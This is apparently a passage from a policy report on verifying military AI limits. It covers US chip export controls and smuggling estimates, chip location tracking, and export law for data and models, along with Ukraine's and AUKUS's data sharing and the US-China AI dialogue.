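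Running a model, or inference, causes a different problem because it is becoming harder to distinguish from training. In reinforcement learning, most of the computing goes into the model's attempts at tasks. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* points out that this needs much less communication between chips than older kinds of training. Slow connections between groups of chips might therefore do little to limit reinforcement learning. Inspectors would need records of what the chips produced, such as those in MIRI's proposed system, which would tie each use of a model to a particular chip and time.

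Some recent models also solve harder problems when they get more computing time for each answer. An army could therefore comply with a cap on training and still make an existing advisory model more capable in a crisis by running it on more chips. A limit on inference would require inspectors to monitor the model while commanders were using it.

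## What export controls on chips, data and models have shown

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted which AI chips companies may sell to China, and the results are the closest thing to a field test of a hardware limit. The main difference from arms control is that the United States imposed this limit without China's agreement, so China has no duty to help enforce it. The Chinese government has denounced the newest rules (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026), and selling the restricted chips is legal inside China (Epoch AI, *Diversion and resale*, 2026).

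Export controls show what one government can achieve alone. Under a treaty, the Chinese government would have to count the chips in China and answer questions about missing ones, which should make private smugglers easier to catch. But if the government itself wanted to cheat, it would be far better than smugglers at hiding chips.

### American chip rules since 2022

The first rule restricted chips that exceeded set values for both arithmetic speed and network bandwidth, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with others. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had less network bandwidth but were about as fast at arithmetic as the banned chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese customers bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s before the Commerce Department restricted both in October 2023. The new rule was much stricter about arithmetic speed,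 so Nvidia designed the H20. It had about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed but high memory bandwidth, which makes it good at running trained models. Chinese customers bought roughly 1.5 million H20s.

Nvidia obeyed the law each time. A treaty that defined forbidden chips by their specifications would give manufacturers the same reason to design chips just below the limit. Most of the proposals count chips in H100-equivalents, and a cap in those units would badly undercount an army's capacity to run models in a crisis. By arithmetic speed, the 1.5 million H20s equal only about 224,000 H100s, but ChinaTalk considers a single H20 arguably better than an H100 for inference.

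In April 2025 the Commerce Department required a licence for the H20 as well, which halted sales. It reversed this three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. China then restricted H20 imports. In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the much faster H200 if the American government received 25% of the proceeds. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which issues the licences, formalised a more flexible review policy in January 2026 and now decides on H200 sales case by case.

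Licensing records usually stay confidential, but the chairman of a congressional committee used his legal powers to publish some in November. Companies had applied to export 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies. The Pentagon added some of the approved buyers to that list only after BIS had cleared their licences, as Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) notes. This is a dual-use problem for licence officers, because the same firm may run a messaging service and also work for the armed forces.

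Few of these chips seem to have arrived. The records mark the approvals "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that in July the official in charge of BIS told Congress that H200 exports had been "minimal". The earliest deliveries described in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) came in August. These also needed Chinese import licences, and each company had to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland. So by 2026 Beijing was also restricting the trade, apparently to protect its own chipmakers.

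Congress may soon tighten the rules again. On 8 December 2026, its negotiators released the text of the annual defence bill, which would ban exports to China of Blackwell chips (the generation after the H200) for 18 months. The bill would also require licences for remote access to AI chips and push allied countries to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). The House had not yet voted on it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*), so some version will probably become law.

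### Chips that report their location

No American law yet requires an AI chip to report its location. The Chip Security Act comes closest, and is one of the bills that congressional leaders agreed to fold into the defence bill. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. That version would give the government a year from enactment to require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has diverted them. Officials could choose software, hardware or periodic visits by an inspector.

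The most demanding option is a ping. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply, and the server measures the delay. Since no signal travels faster than light,

distance to the chip ≤ speed of light × delay ÷ 2

A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Slow equipment can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer, so a fast reply can rule out whole countries. But the reply only proves the location of whoever holds the chip's secret key, so Scher and Thiergart worry about stolen keys.

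The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But a congressman who cosponsored the bill says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm this, and the congressman has nothing in writing.

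Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, sensibly objects that "periodic" inspections need not be unannounced, and an owner who knows the date can prepare. Shepardson and Freifeld say only that the December text requires businesses to track their chips. If it keeps the earlier choice of mechanisms, officials could enforce it for years without any chip reporting its location.

For arms control, the bill matters mostly as a trial. If millions of chips responded reliably to pings, negotiators would learn much more about the false alarm rate and the cost than they can from engineering studies. They would still have to persuade China to rely on a system that an American company built under an American law.

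### How many chips were smuggled

Three research groups have estimated how many restricted chips reached China illegally. The first estimate is in chips, and the other two are in H100-equivalents.

| Estimate | Period | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | about 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100s | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100s | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

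Epoch AI used two methods to estimate how many chips were smuggled into China. The first added up the chips that indictments and journalists describe as diverted or missing, about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted the total for false allegations and undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000. The second multiplied the number of sellers in China by the volume each might handle, which gave a median of about 700,000.

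The ranges are wide because nobody knows what share of smuggling comes to light. Epoch AI allows for anything between 10% and 80%. If investigators had found 100,000 chips (an invented figure), the true total would be

100,000 ÷ 0.8 = 125,000 or 100,000 ÷ 0.1 = 1,000,000

The rough agreement between the three groups' estimates is weaker evidence of their accuracy than it seems. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI used part of the CNAS model for its count of sellers. ChinaTalk also raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 after news of a single criminal case.

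Trade statistics provide a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of such exports to China. The gap is consistent with smuggling, though customs services also differ in how they classify goods and record their origin. The IAEA similarly caught Syria giving two different stories about barite. A treaty monitor could compare customs records at little cost.

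In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people associated with the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of AI technology to China. One of them, a contractor, pleaded guilty in October, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). Also in October, federal agents arrested a Californian company owner accused of smuggling more than $300 million of servers, the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) reports.

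On 8 December prosecutors announced a new indictment in the $2.5 billion case. It adds the owner of a company that makes parts for Chinese missiles and radars, and also involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company (Viviani, 2026, *Chinese missile parts supplier, Megaspeed linked in $2.5B Nvidia server smuggling case*). These are allegations, and a defendant's missile business doesn't establish that the chips trained any weapon's software. In April, Epoch AI counted Super Micro and Megaspeed as separate cases, which together made up almost nine-tenths of its estimate of 282,000. If the two cases involve some of the same servers, the estimate counts those servers twice.

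The uncertainty is as worrying for a treaty as the total. The example training run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP needs 10,000 chips, about 1.5% of Epoch AI's median estimate, so an error much smaller than the estimate's range could hide a violation of the stricter proposed limits. But the smuggled chips went to many buyers, so someone would have to gather them in one place. ChinaTalk also doubts how useful they are in large clusters, because Nvidia wouldn't repair them.

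But hardly anyone tried to track chips, so these figures don't show that tracking fails. Nobody kept the directory Shavit proposes, which would record chip owners from the factory onwards. CNAS (2025) attributes part of the problem to BIS's enforcement budget, which has shrunk in real terms while the US government has given the agency far more to do.

### Chinese chips, rented chips and Chinese models

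China gets most of its computing power in ways that American smuggling prosecutions can't touch. ChinaTalk's estimates, in H100-equivalents, are as follows.

| Source of compute | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips abroad that Chinese companies use remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
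| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

A second ChinaTalk analyst worked from what China needs to train and run its models and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The two analysts didn't compare estimates until afterwards, but they claim only to have the order of magnitude right.

The largest category is remote use. A Chinese company can generally rent chips in a foreign data centre legally, because the chips never enter China. ChinaTalk says that network delays between China and the data centre make rented chips unsuitable for large training runs. This seems too confident, since the chips that need to exchange data quickly are all in the same building, and only instructions and results travel to China. A treaty that capped the chips on each country's territory would have the same loophole unless it also covered renting.

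Chinese chip production has grown quickly. Huawei began making its Ascend 910B and 910C chips in early 2024, and China has since acquired about 600,000 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs. According to their specifications, a 910C has about three-quarters of the performance of an H100 and a 910B about a third, but outsiders haven't confirmed that the chips perform as specified. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, July 2025) found that Chinese hardware was closing the gap but still faced major bottlenecks.

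It is hard to say how much of this growth the controls caused. They gave Chinese companies a strong reason to buy from Huawei but made it harder for Huawei to obtain manufacturing equipment. Without them, Chinese chipmakers might have sold fewer chips or made better ones. China has also restricted imports of American chips that the US government was willing to let companies sell there.

The models are even weaker evidence. China's best models are some months behind the best American ones. Supporters of the controls may credit the controls for that gap and opponents may point to how small it is, but neither side can show what would have happened without the controls. A developer could have trained a given model on H800s bought while they were legal, on Huawei's chips or on rented chips, and better algorithms can make up for a shortage of hardware.

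Other effects are easier to attribute to the controls. Nvidia designed the A800, H800 and H20 because of them, and without them there would have been no reason to smuggle chips. Both effects are to be expected when a limit binds the seller but leaves the buyer free to evade it. Under a treaty, the buyer's government would also have obligations, so the amount of smuggling since 2022 is a poor predictor of cheating under a treaty.

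### Processors found in drones

These rules barely address the chips inside drones. Ukraine's military intelligence reported in 2025 that the V2U, a Russian drone that selects its own targets, carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin module in a Chinese-made minicomputer. Ukrainian investigators had earlier found an older Jetson module, the TX2, in Russia's Lancet attack drone. Nvidia sells Jetson modules for robots, cameras and student projects, and they ended up in Russian weapons despite Western sanctions on Russia.

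A limit on such processors would be much harder to enforce than one on data-centre chips. Ten smuggled Jetson modules can guide ten drones, while a handful of smuggled data-centre chips won't train a leading model. A module runs off a battery and fits in a coat pocket, so inspectors would have no large site to look for. They also couldn't learn much from sales records, because a buyer with a plausible civilian business might order thousands.

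The draft treaty on superintelligence sets its threshold at sixteen connected H100s, far more computing power than any drone carries. Lowering the threshold enough to include the Jetson would also bring farm machinery and warehouse robots under regulation. For weapons this small, export controls can raise the price and delay deliveries, but the wreckage in Ukraine gives little reason to expect them to do more.

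### Export law for algorithms, data and models

Governments also control exports of software and technical information. In a 2026 analysis, SIPRI explains how these older rules apply to AI. Many states base their export laws on the lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about forty countries that coordinates controls on arms and dual-use goods. The lists cover physical items, such as military vehicles, and the software and technology connected with them.

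Export controls cover software that a control list names, or that was "specially designed or modified" for developing, producing or using a controlled item. Technology means the specific information needed for those three purposes, and it is controlled only if it is "required" to reach the performance or functions that put the item on the list. Basic scientific research and anything in the public domain are generally exempt.

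The parts of the tank classifier fare differently under these tests:

- The learning algorithm would almost certainly escape. SIPRI expects most basic algorithms to fail the "required" test because they have so many uses, even when the finished model is controlled.
- Raw drone footage is less clear, because a mapping company might film the same fields. But as the army selects frames, draws boxes round the tanks and names each type, the collection shows more and more plainly what it is for.
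- The trained weights may count as software "specially designed" for a weapon, particularly once a manufacturer has adapted them to a controlled drone.

SIPRI notes that many arms producers collect and label their own data or commission a dataset for one purpose. Such data is easier for a licensing officer to classify, because the officer can ask what the labels mean and who ordered them. A commercial collection of street scenes is much harder to classify, although an army might use either to train the same drone. SIPRI warns that controlling every widely useful dataset and model would seriously disrupt AI development and trade.

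The legal tests depend largely on how easily military uses of a technology can be told apart from civilian ones, which Vaynman and Volpe call distinguishability. A treaty could therefore probably define "labelled images of armoured vehicles" more clearly than "military learning algorithm". The clearer definition would help with declarations but not with finding undeclared copies.

Export controls on models and data are hard to enforce because both can cross borders without leaving a physical trace. An engineer can email a model to a colleague abroad without any customs officer seeing it. According to SIPRI, investigators have to rely on specialised audits and digital forensics. Some researchers don't realise that they are exporters. Governments also differ in how strictly they interpret the term "specially designed", so a company might need a licence for a file in one country but not in another.

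States can use catch-all controls even on files that no control list mentions. These controls cover exports meant for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and exports for military use in a country under a United Nations arms embargo. SIPRI suggests extending the military-use controls to other risky destinations and users. It also suggests that governments state publicly which uses of AI, such as fully autonomous weapons, should trigger the controls, because there is no agreed list of especially dangerous military uses.

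These laws could also hinder arms control. If the army gave a rival its labelled tank images as a confidence-building measure, it would be exporting the kind of specialised data that the law controls most effectively. Agreements to exchange such data, or to let foreign inspectors copy model weights, would probably each need a legal exemption.

### What open-weight models do to the controls

An open-weight model has weights that its developer has published for anyone to download. The public-domain exemption generally covers such material, and requiring an export licence would achieve nothing once copies exist around the world. A government could order the developer to take the file down, but it could not make everyone with a copy delete it.

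Open weights also weaken the chip controls, because an army that downloads a model can skip the expensive training. A limit on chips would still affect how many copies the army could run at once and could prevent it from training a better model, but it would not remove the abilities of models already published.

Ending the exemption for the most capable models would stop some future releases, but it would seriously harm open research. It would work only if every country with a leading developer did the same, since an army can download a foreign model as easily as a domestic one. One government's export law can't achieve this, so an agreement between rivals would have an advantage here over unilateral controls.

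A published model would still lack some military value until an army retrained it on labelled footage from the front. If the army buys that footage abroad, the seller may need an export licence. But Ukraine and Russia film their own battlefields every day, so the most sensitive data need never cross a border and become subject to export law.

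## What states have actually exchanged and agreed

Ukraine lets some foreigners train software on its footage. This is closer to the data exchanges experts propose than anything rivals have done, but the recipients are allies and the purpose is to build better weapons. The United States and China have agreed only on some general statements about human control, a series of talks, and a channel for reporting incidents.

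### Ukraine's footage

Ukraine first offered military data to its own defence companies. *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training* (Gosselin-Malo, 2026) describes the Dataroom, a secure digital environment where these companies can train and validate their algorithms. In March 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, then the defence minister, made a similar offer to allies. He said they could train models on constantly updated photographs and video without Ukraine giving away sensitive data (Hunder, 2026, *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models*). Allies had been asking for the footage, and Ukraine wanted the resulting models for its war against Russia. A month later Ukraine announced a partnership with Germany involving data from DELTA, the Ukrainian battlefield management system, according to *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (Antoniuk,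 2026).

More is known about the agreement with Britain. On 24 August the leaders of Ukraine and Britain signed a declaration on AI, and Britain became the first foreign partner with access to Avengers AI Labs, the platform that holds Ukraine's 5 million labelled frames. The UK government's *Joint Declaration of Intent* sets out plans for jointly developed models, secure arrangements for data and computing, and joint work on assurance, meaning evidence that a system behaves as intended. Each country keeps control of its own data, national export laws still apply, and the declaration creates no legal obligations.

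Livingstone (2026) reports in *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* that Ukraine anonymises the data and releases it after a delay, to avoid endangering soldiers who are still fighting. British companies work inside a secure perimeter and can't download the dataset.

The no-download rule protects the pictures better than the information in them, because a model trained on the platform presumably has to be exported to guide a British drone. Anyone who obtained the model's weights could look for disguises that fool it, and some of those might also fool Ukraine's own classifiers, which were trained on the same footage.

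The partnership has produced little so far. The UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology* lists pilot projects with three British startups. The first technology to be used will combine Ukrainian data with British equipment to turn buried fibre-optic cables into a sensor that protects a defence site from protesters and spies. Another project explores low-power AI chips for drones. A defence source told Janes (2026) that Britain was considering using the data to identify targets and support decisions. In late September the British defence ministry was still inviting up to a dozen companies to propose uses for the platform.

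### Shared algorithms in AUKUS

Australia, Britain and the United States have gone further and exchanged models. They cooperate on military technology under AUKUS, a security partnership they formed in 2021. In April 2023 they flew a mixed group of drones over a British training area and used AI to find and track military vehicles. The British defence ministry said the three countries swapped models during the trial and retrained some while the drones were in the air.

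Later that year their defence ministers announced a plan to run common algorithms on the P-8A, a patrol aircraft that all three fly. The algorithms would process data from each country's sonobuoys, the floating sensors that aircraft drop to listen for submarines. Sonar recordings are sensitive because they can reveal which submarines a navy can hear.

American export law was one of the main obstacles. It required licences for sharing much military technology, even with close allies, until the State Department created an exemption for Australia and Britain in August 2024. The exemption still doesn't cover some technologies. Since these allies needed three years to reach this exemption, rivals who wanted to exchange labelled tank images would probably need longer.

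### Why rivals are a harder case

Allies can exchange data without verifying anything. Ukraine hasn't promised Britain to limit its weapons, so Britain has no reason to ask whether Ukraine is hiding a second dataset or a forbidden classifier. Most of the difficulties with training transcripts and sealed computers arise only when one side may be breaking a promise.

Allies also risk less by revealing information to each other. In the invented bargaining example, inspections lowered an army's payoff by 6 because its rival could exploit what it learned. Britain does not expect to need to hide its tanks from Ukrainian drones, so the same disclosure harms Ukraine much less, and Ukraine gets British expertise in return. Ukraine also has good reason to supply accurate labels, because it hopes to use the models that British companies train on them, whereas a rival might prefer to supply misleading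 ones.

The British agreement suggests that rivals such as Ukraine and Russia would share very little. Britain has armed Ukraine throughout the war and signed a hundred-year partnership with it, but Ukraine still doesn't let Britain take home a copy of the images.

The technical arrangement might be more useful than the political example. Engineers are learning how to let outsiders work with military images without handing them over, which an information barrier for training data would also have to do. But Ukraine controls the computer on its platform. Partners who trust Ukraine can accept that, whereas an inspector would have to rely on the state under inspection to run the test. The delay in getting images does little harm to a company designing next year's drone, but it would prevent an inspector from checking the classifier the army is currently using.

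### American and Chinese statements since 2024

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They didn't say how either country would show that it was maintaining that control.

Little followed for a year and a half. When President Trump met Xi in South Korea in October 2025, China raised AI as a possible area of cooperation, but the two sides didn't discuss it in depth or hold further talks, according to CNAS (2026). After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the leaders had agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

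The plan became more specific in September, when Xi came to Washington. Before the visit, American officials proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) then announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for reporting incidents. Super intelligence is the Trump administration's term for AI in general, so the talks aren't limited by their name to machines far beyond human ability. The Chinese State Council's version, which ChinaTechNews quotes in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses the ordinary term but is otherwise almost identical. Neither announcement defines an incident.

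Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for more communication about AI's safety risks and wanted AI to remain under human control, but it doesn't mention military decisions. It presents these views as Xi's own, while saying that both sides agreed on a planned "action plan" for relations in general.

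| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Talks (September 2026) | "SI Dialogue", with the next exchange by November | "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange in November |
| Incidents (September 2026) | A channel for SI incidents | A channel for AI incidents |
| Human control (November 2026) | Both presidents agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions | Xi said AI should always remain under human control |

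The Chinese account doesn't contradict Bessent's. Official summaries of such meetings are short, and Xi's general principle would cover military decisions too. But the more specific promise from Shenzhen rests on an American minister's description in an interview, whereas for September there are two written announcements to compare. Neither Bessent nor Xinhua quoted an agreed text. More than a week later, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

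The missing text matters because Bessent described the promise in more than one way. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, but later said that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. If a general orders an offensive and sends a hundred drones that each use a tank classifier to choose a target, the drones comply with the second version because a human launched the operation. Under the first, a person might have to take part in each of the hundred attacks. One army could follow the looser version and the other the stricter one, and both could say they were keeping the agreement.

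"Involved" is just as unclear. It could mean that an officer weighs the evidence before each strike, or that an operator approves every object the classifier marks.

None of these agreements requires either country to hand over algorithms, training data or model weights. They don't cap chips or compute, and they give neither side inspection rights. The United States was still restricting chips on its own, and in the week of the Shenzhen meeting it tightened the rules again, including for data centres abroad where Chinese companies rent computing power. Trump rejected global regulation of AI on the day he met Xi, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

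### Lonergan's case for calling it confidence-building

In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) evaluates the September measures as confidence-building measures rather than arms control, because they lack verification and enforcement and wouldn't slow AI development in either country or change which one is ahead. She argues that they might make the two rivals more transparent to each other and reduce the risk that an accident escalates.

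Lonergan thinks both governments have reasons to want this. They are competing fiercely over AI, but they also worry about its effect on decisions to use nuclear weapons. As early as 2021, a Chinese position paper warned that military AI could cause strategic miscalculation and escalate conflicts. China's leaders also see AI as a possible threat to the Communist Party's rule, a worry Washington doesn't share, so the two governments may disagree about which incidents belong in the new channel. For example, Chinese officials might treat a chatbot that spreads criticism of the party as a security incident, while American officials might consider it free speech.

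Her description fits the dialogue and the incident channel well, but it fits the Shenzhen understanding, which came two weeks after her article, slightly less well. A promise that AI won't start major military operations restricts how states use weapons. If both governments have really made that promise, it would count as arms control in the strict sense, although nobody can verify compliance.

### Whether to start with talks

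Several analysts recommend starting with modest steps of this kind. CNAS considers military AI the most tractable subject for American and Chinese officials to discuss, because both countries want to avoid unintended escalation. It expects talks to prevent some crises at best, and recommends that experts from both sides discuss AI in nuclear operations at working level. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend a permanent forum modelled partly on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement. The two armed forces have discussed safety at sea under that agreement since 1998, though dangerous encounters have continued. Godek and Elmgren find that such talks last when the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides gain something practical.

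Some Chinese experts also favour a narrow approach. *China US launch AI dialogue* summarises the views of a researcher at Tsinghua University who calls a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic". She suggests technical exchanges on how to evaluate AI safety, exercises based on AI accidents, and work on shared terminology. Her colleague Sun Chenghao would extend the 2024 nuclear statement to other nuclear powers. The evaluation exchanges would come closest to sharing technical information, but they could cover only civilian models.

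Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants the talks to achieve more, including agreements that would place some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on America's, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Brookings objects that this treats a dialogue about risk as if it were an arms control negotiation. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, proposes that the two governments define red lines on matters such as cyber operations and autonomous military escalation. Brookings thinks this is also too ambitious for the next phase.

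Brookings is probably right about what is possible soon, because constraints on development would need monitoring equipment that Harack and colleagues estimate is about five years away. McGuire's goals are still a useful reminder of what the smaller steps leave out. The two countries could keep putting AI into more weapons for years even if their meetings went well.

Other states also learn little about a government from its general promises. A state that planned to let software choose targets could sign a statement about human control as readily as one that didn't, because signing requires no sacrifice and nobody can detect a violation. An incident channel is somewhat more informative, since each side at least learns whether the other answers. It can also compare the reports it receives with its own intelligence, or with the wreckage if a drone has crashed on one of its ships.

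After Trump and Xi met in 2025, an opinion article in Breaking Defense (2025) suggested that the presidents ask their governments to work out how to implement and verify the nuclear statement. This would test their intentions more than another summit declaration would, because officials would have to decide what human control means in practice and what evidence of it each side could show without exposing its nuclear command system.

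### Wider declarations and the UN talks

The United States launched the Political Declaration on military AI in 2023, and nearly 60 states have endorsed it. Its signatories agree that the training data sources, design and documentation of their military AI should be open to inspection and audit, but only by their own defence personnel. They also agree to publish appropriate information about how they carry out the declaration, and each state decides what is appropriate. Neither China nor Russia was among the signatories.

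Governments have also held three summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). About 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed the document from the second summit, in Seoul in 2024. Support was weaker at the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Reuters counted 35 signatories among the 85 countries attending, and neither the United States nor China signed, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. The text encouraged countries to share information about national oversight where this was consistent with their security, so signatories can withhold whatever they consider sensitive.

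The UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Between 2014 and 2025, the talks produced a set of guiding principles but no treaty or verification system. In November 2023, governments gave the negotiating group until 2026 to draft elements of a possible agreement. The group decides by consensus, so any state can keep inspections out of the text. The convention has no inspectors of its own, so if states added rules on autonomous weapons and wanted to check compliance, they would have to create a new system, perhaps using the sealed attack records that Gubrud and Altmann propose.
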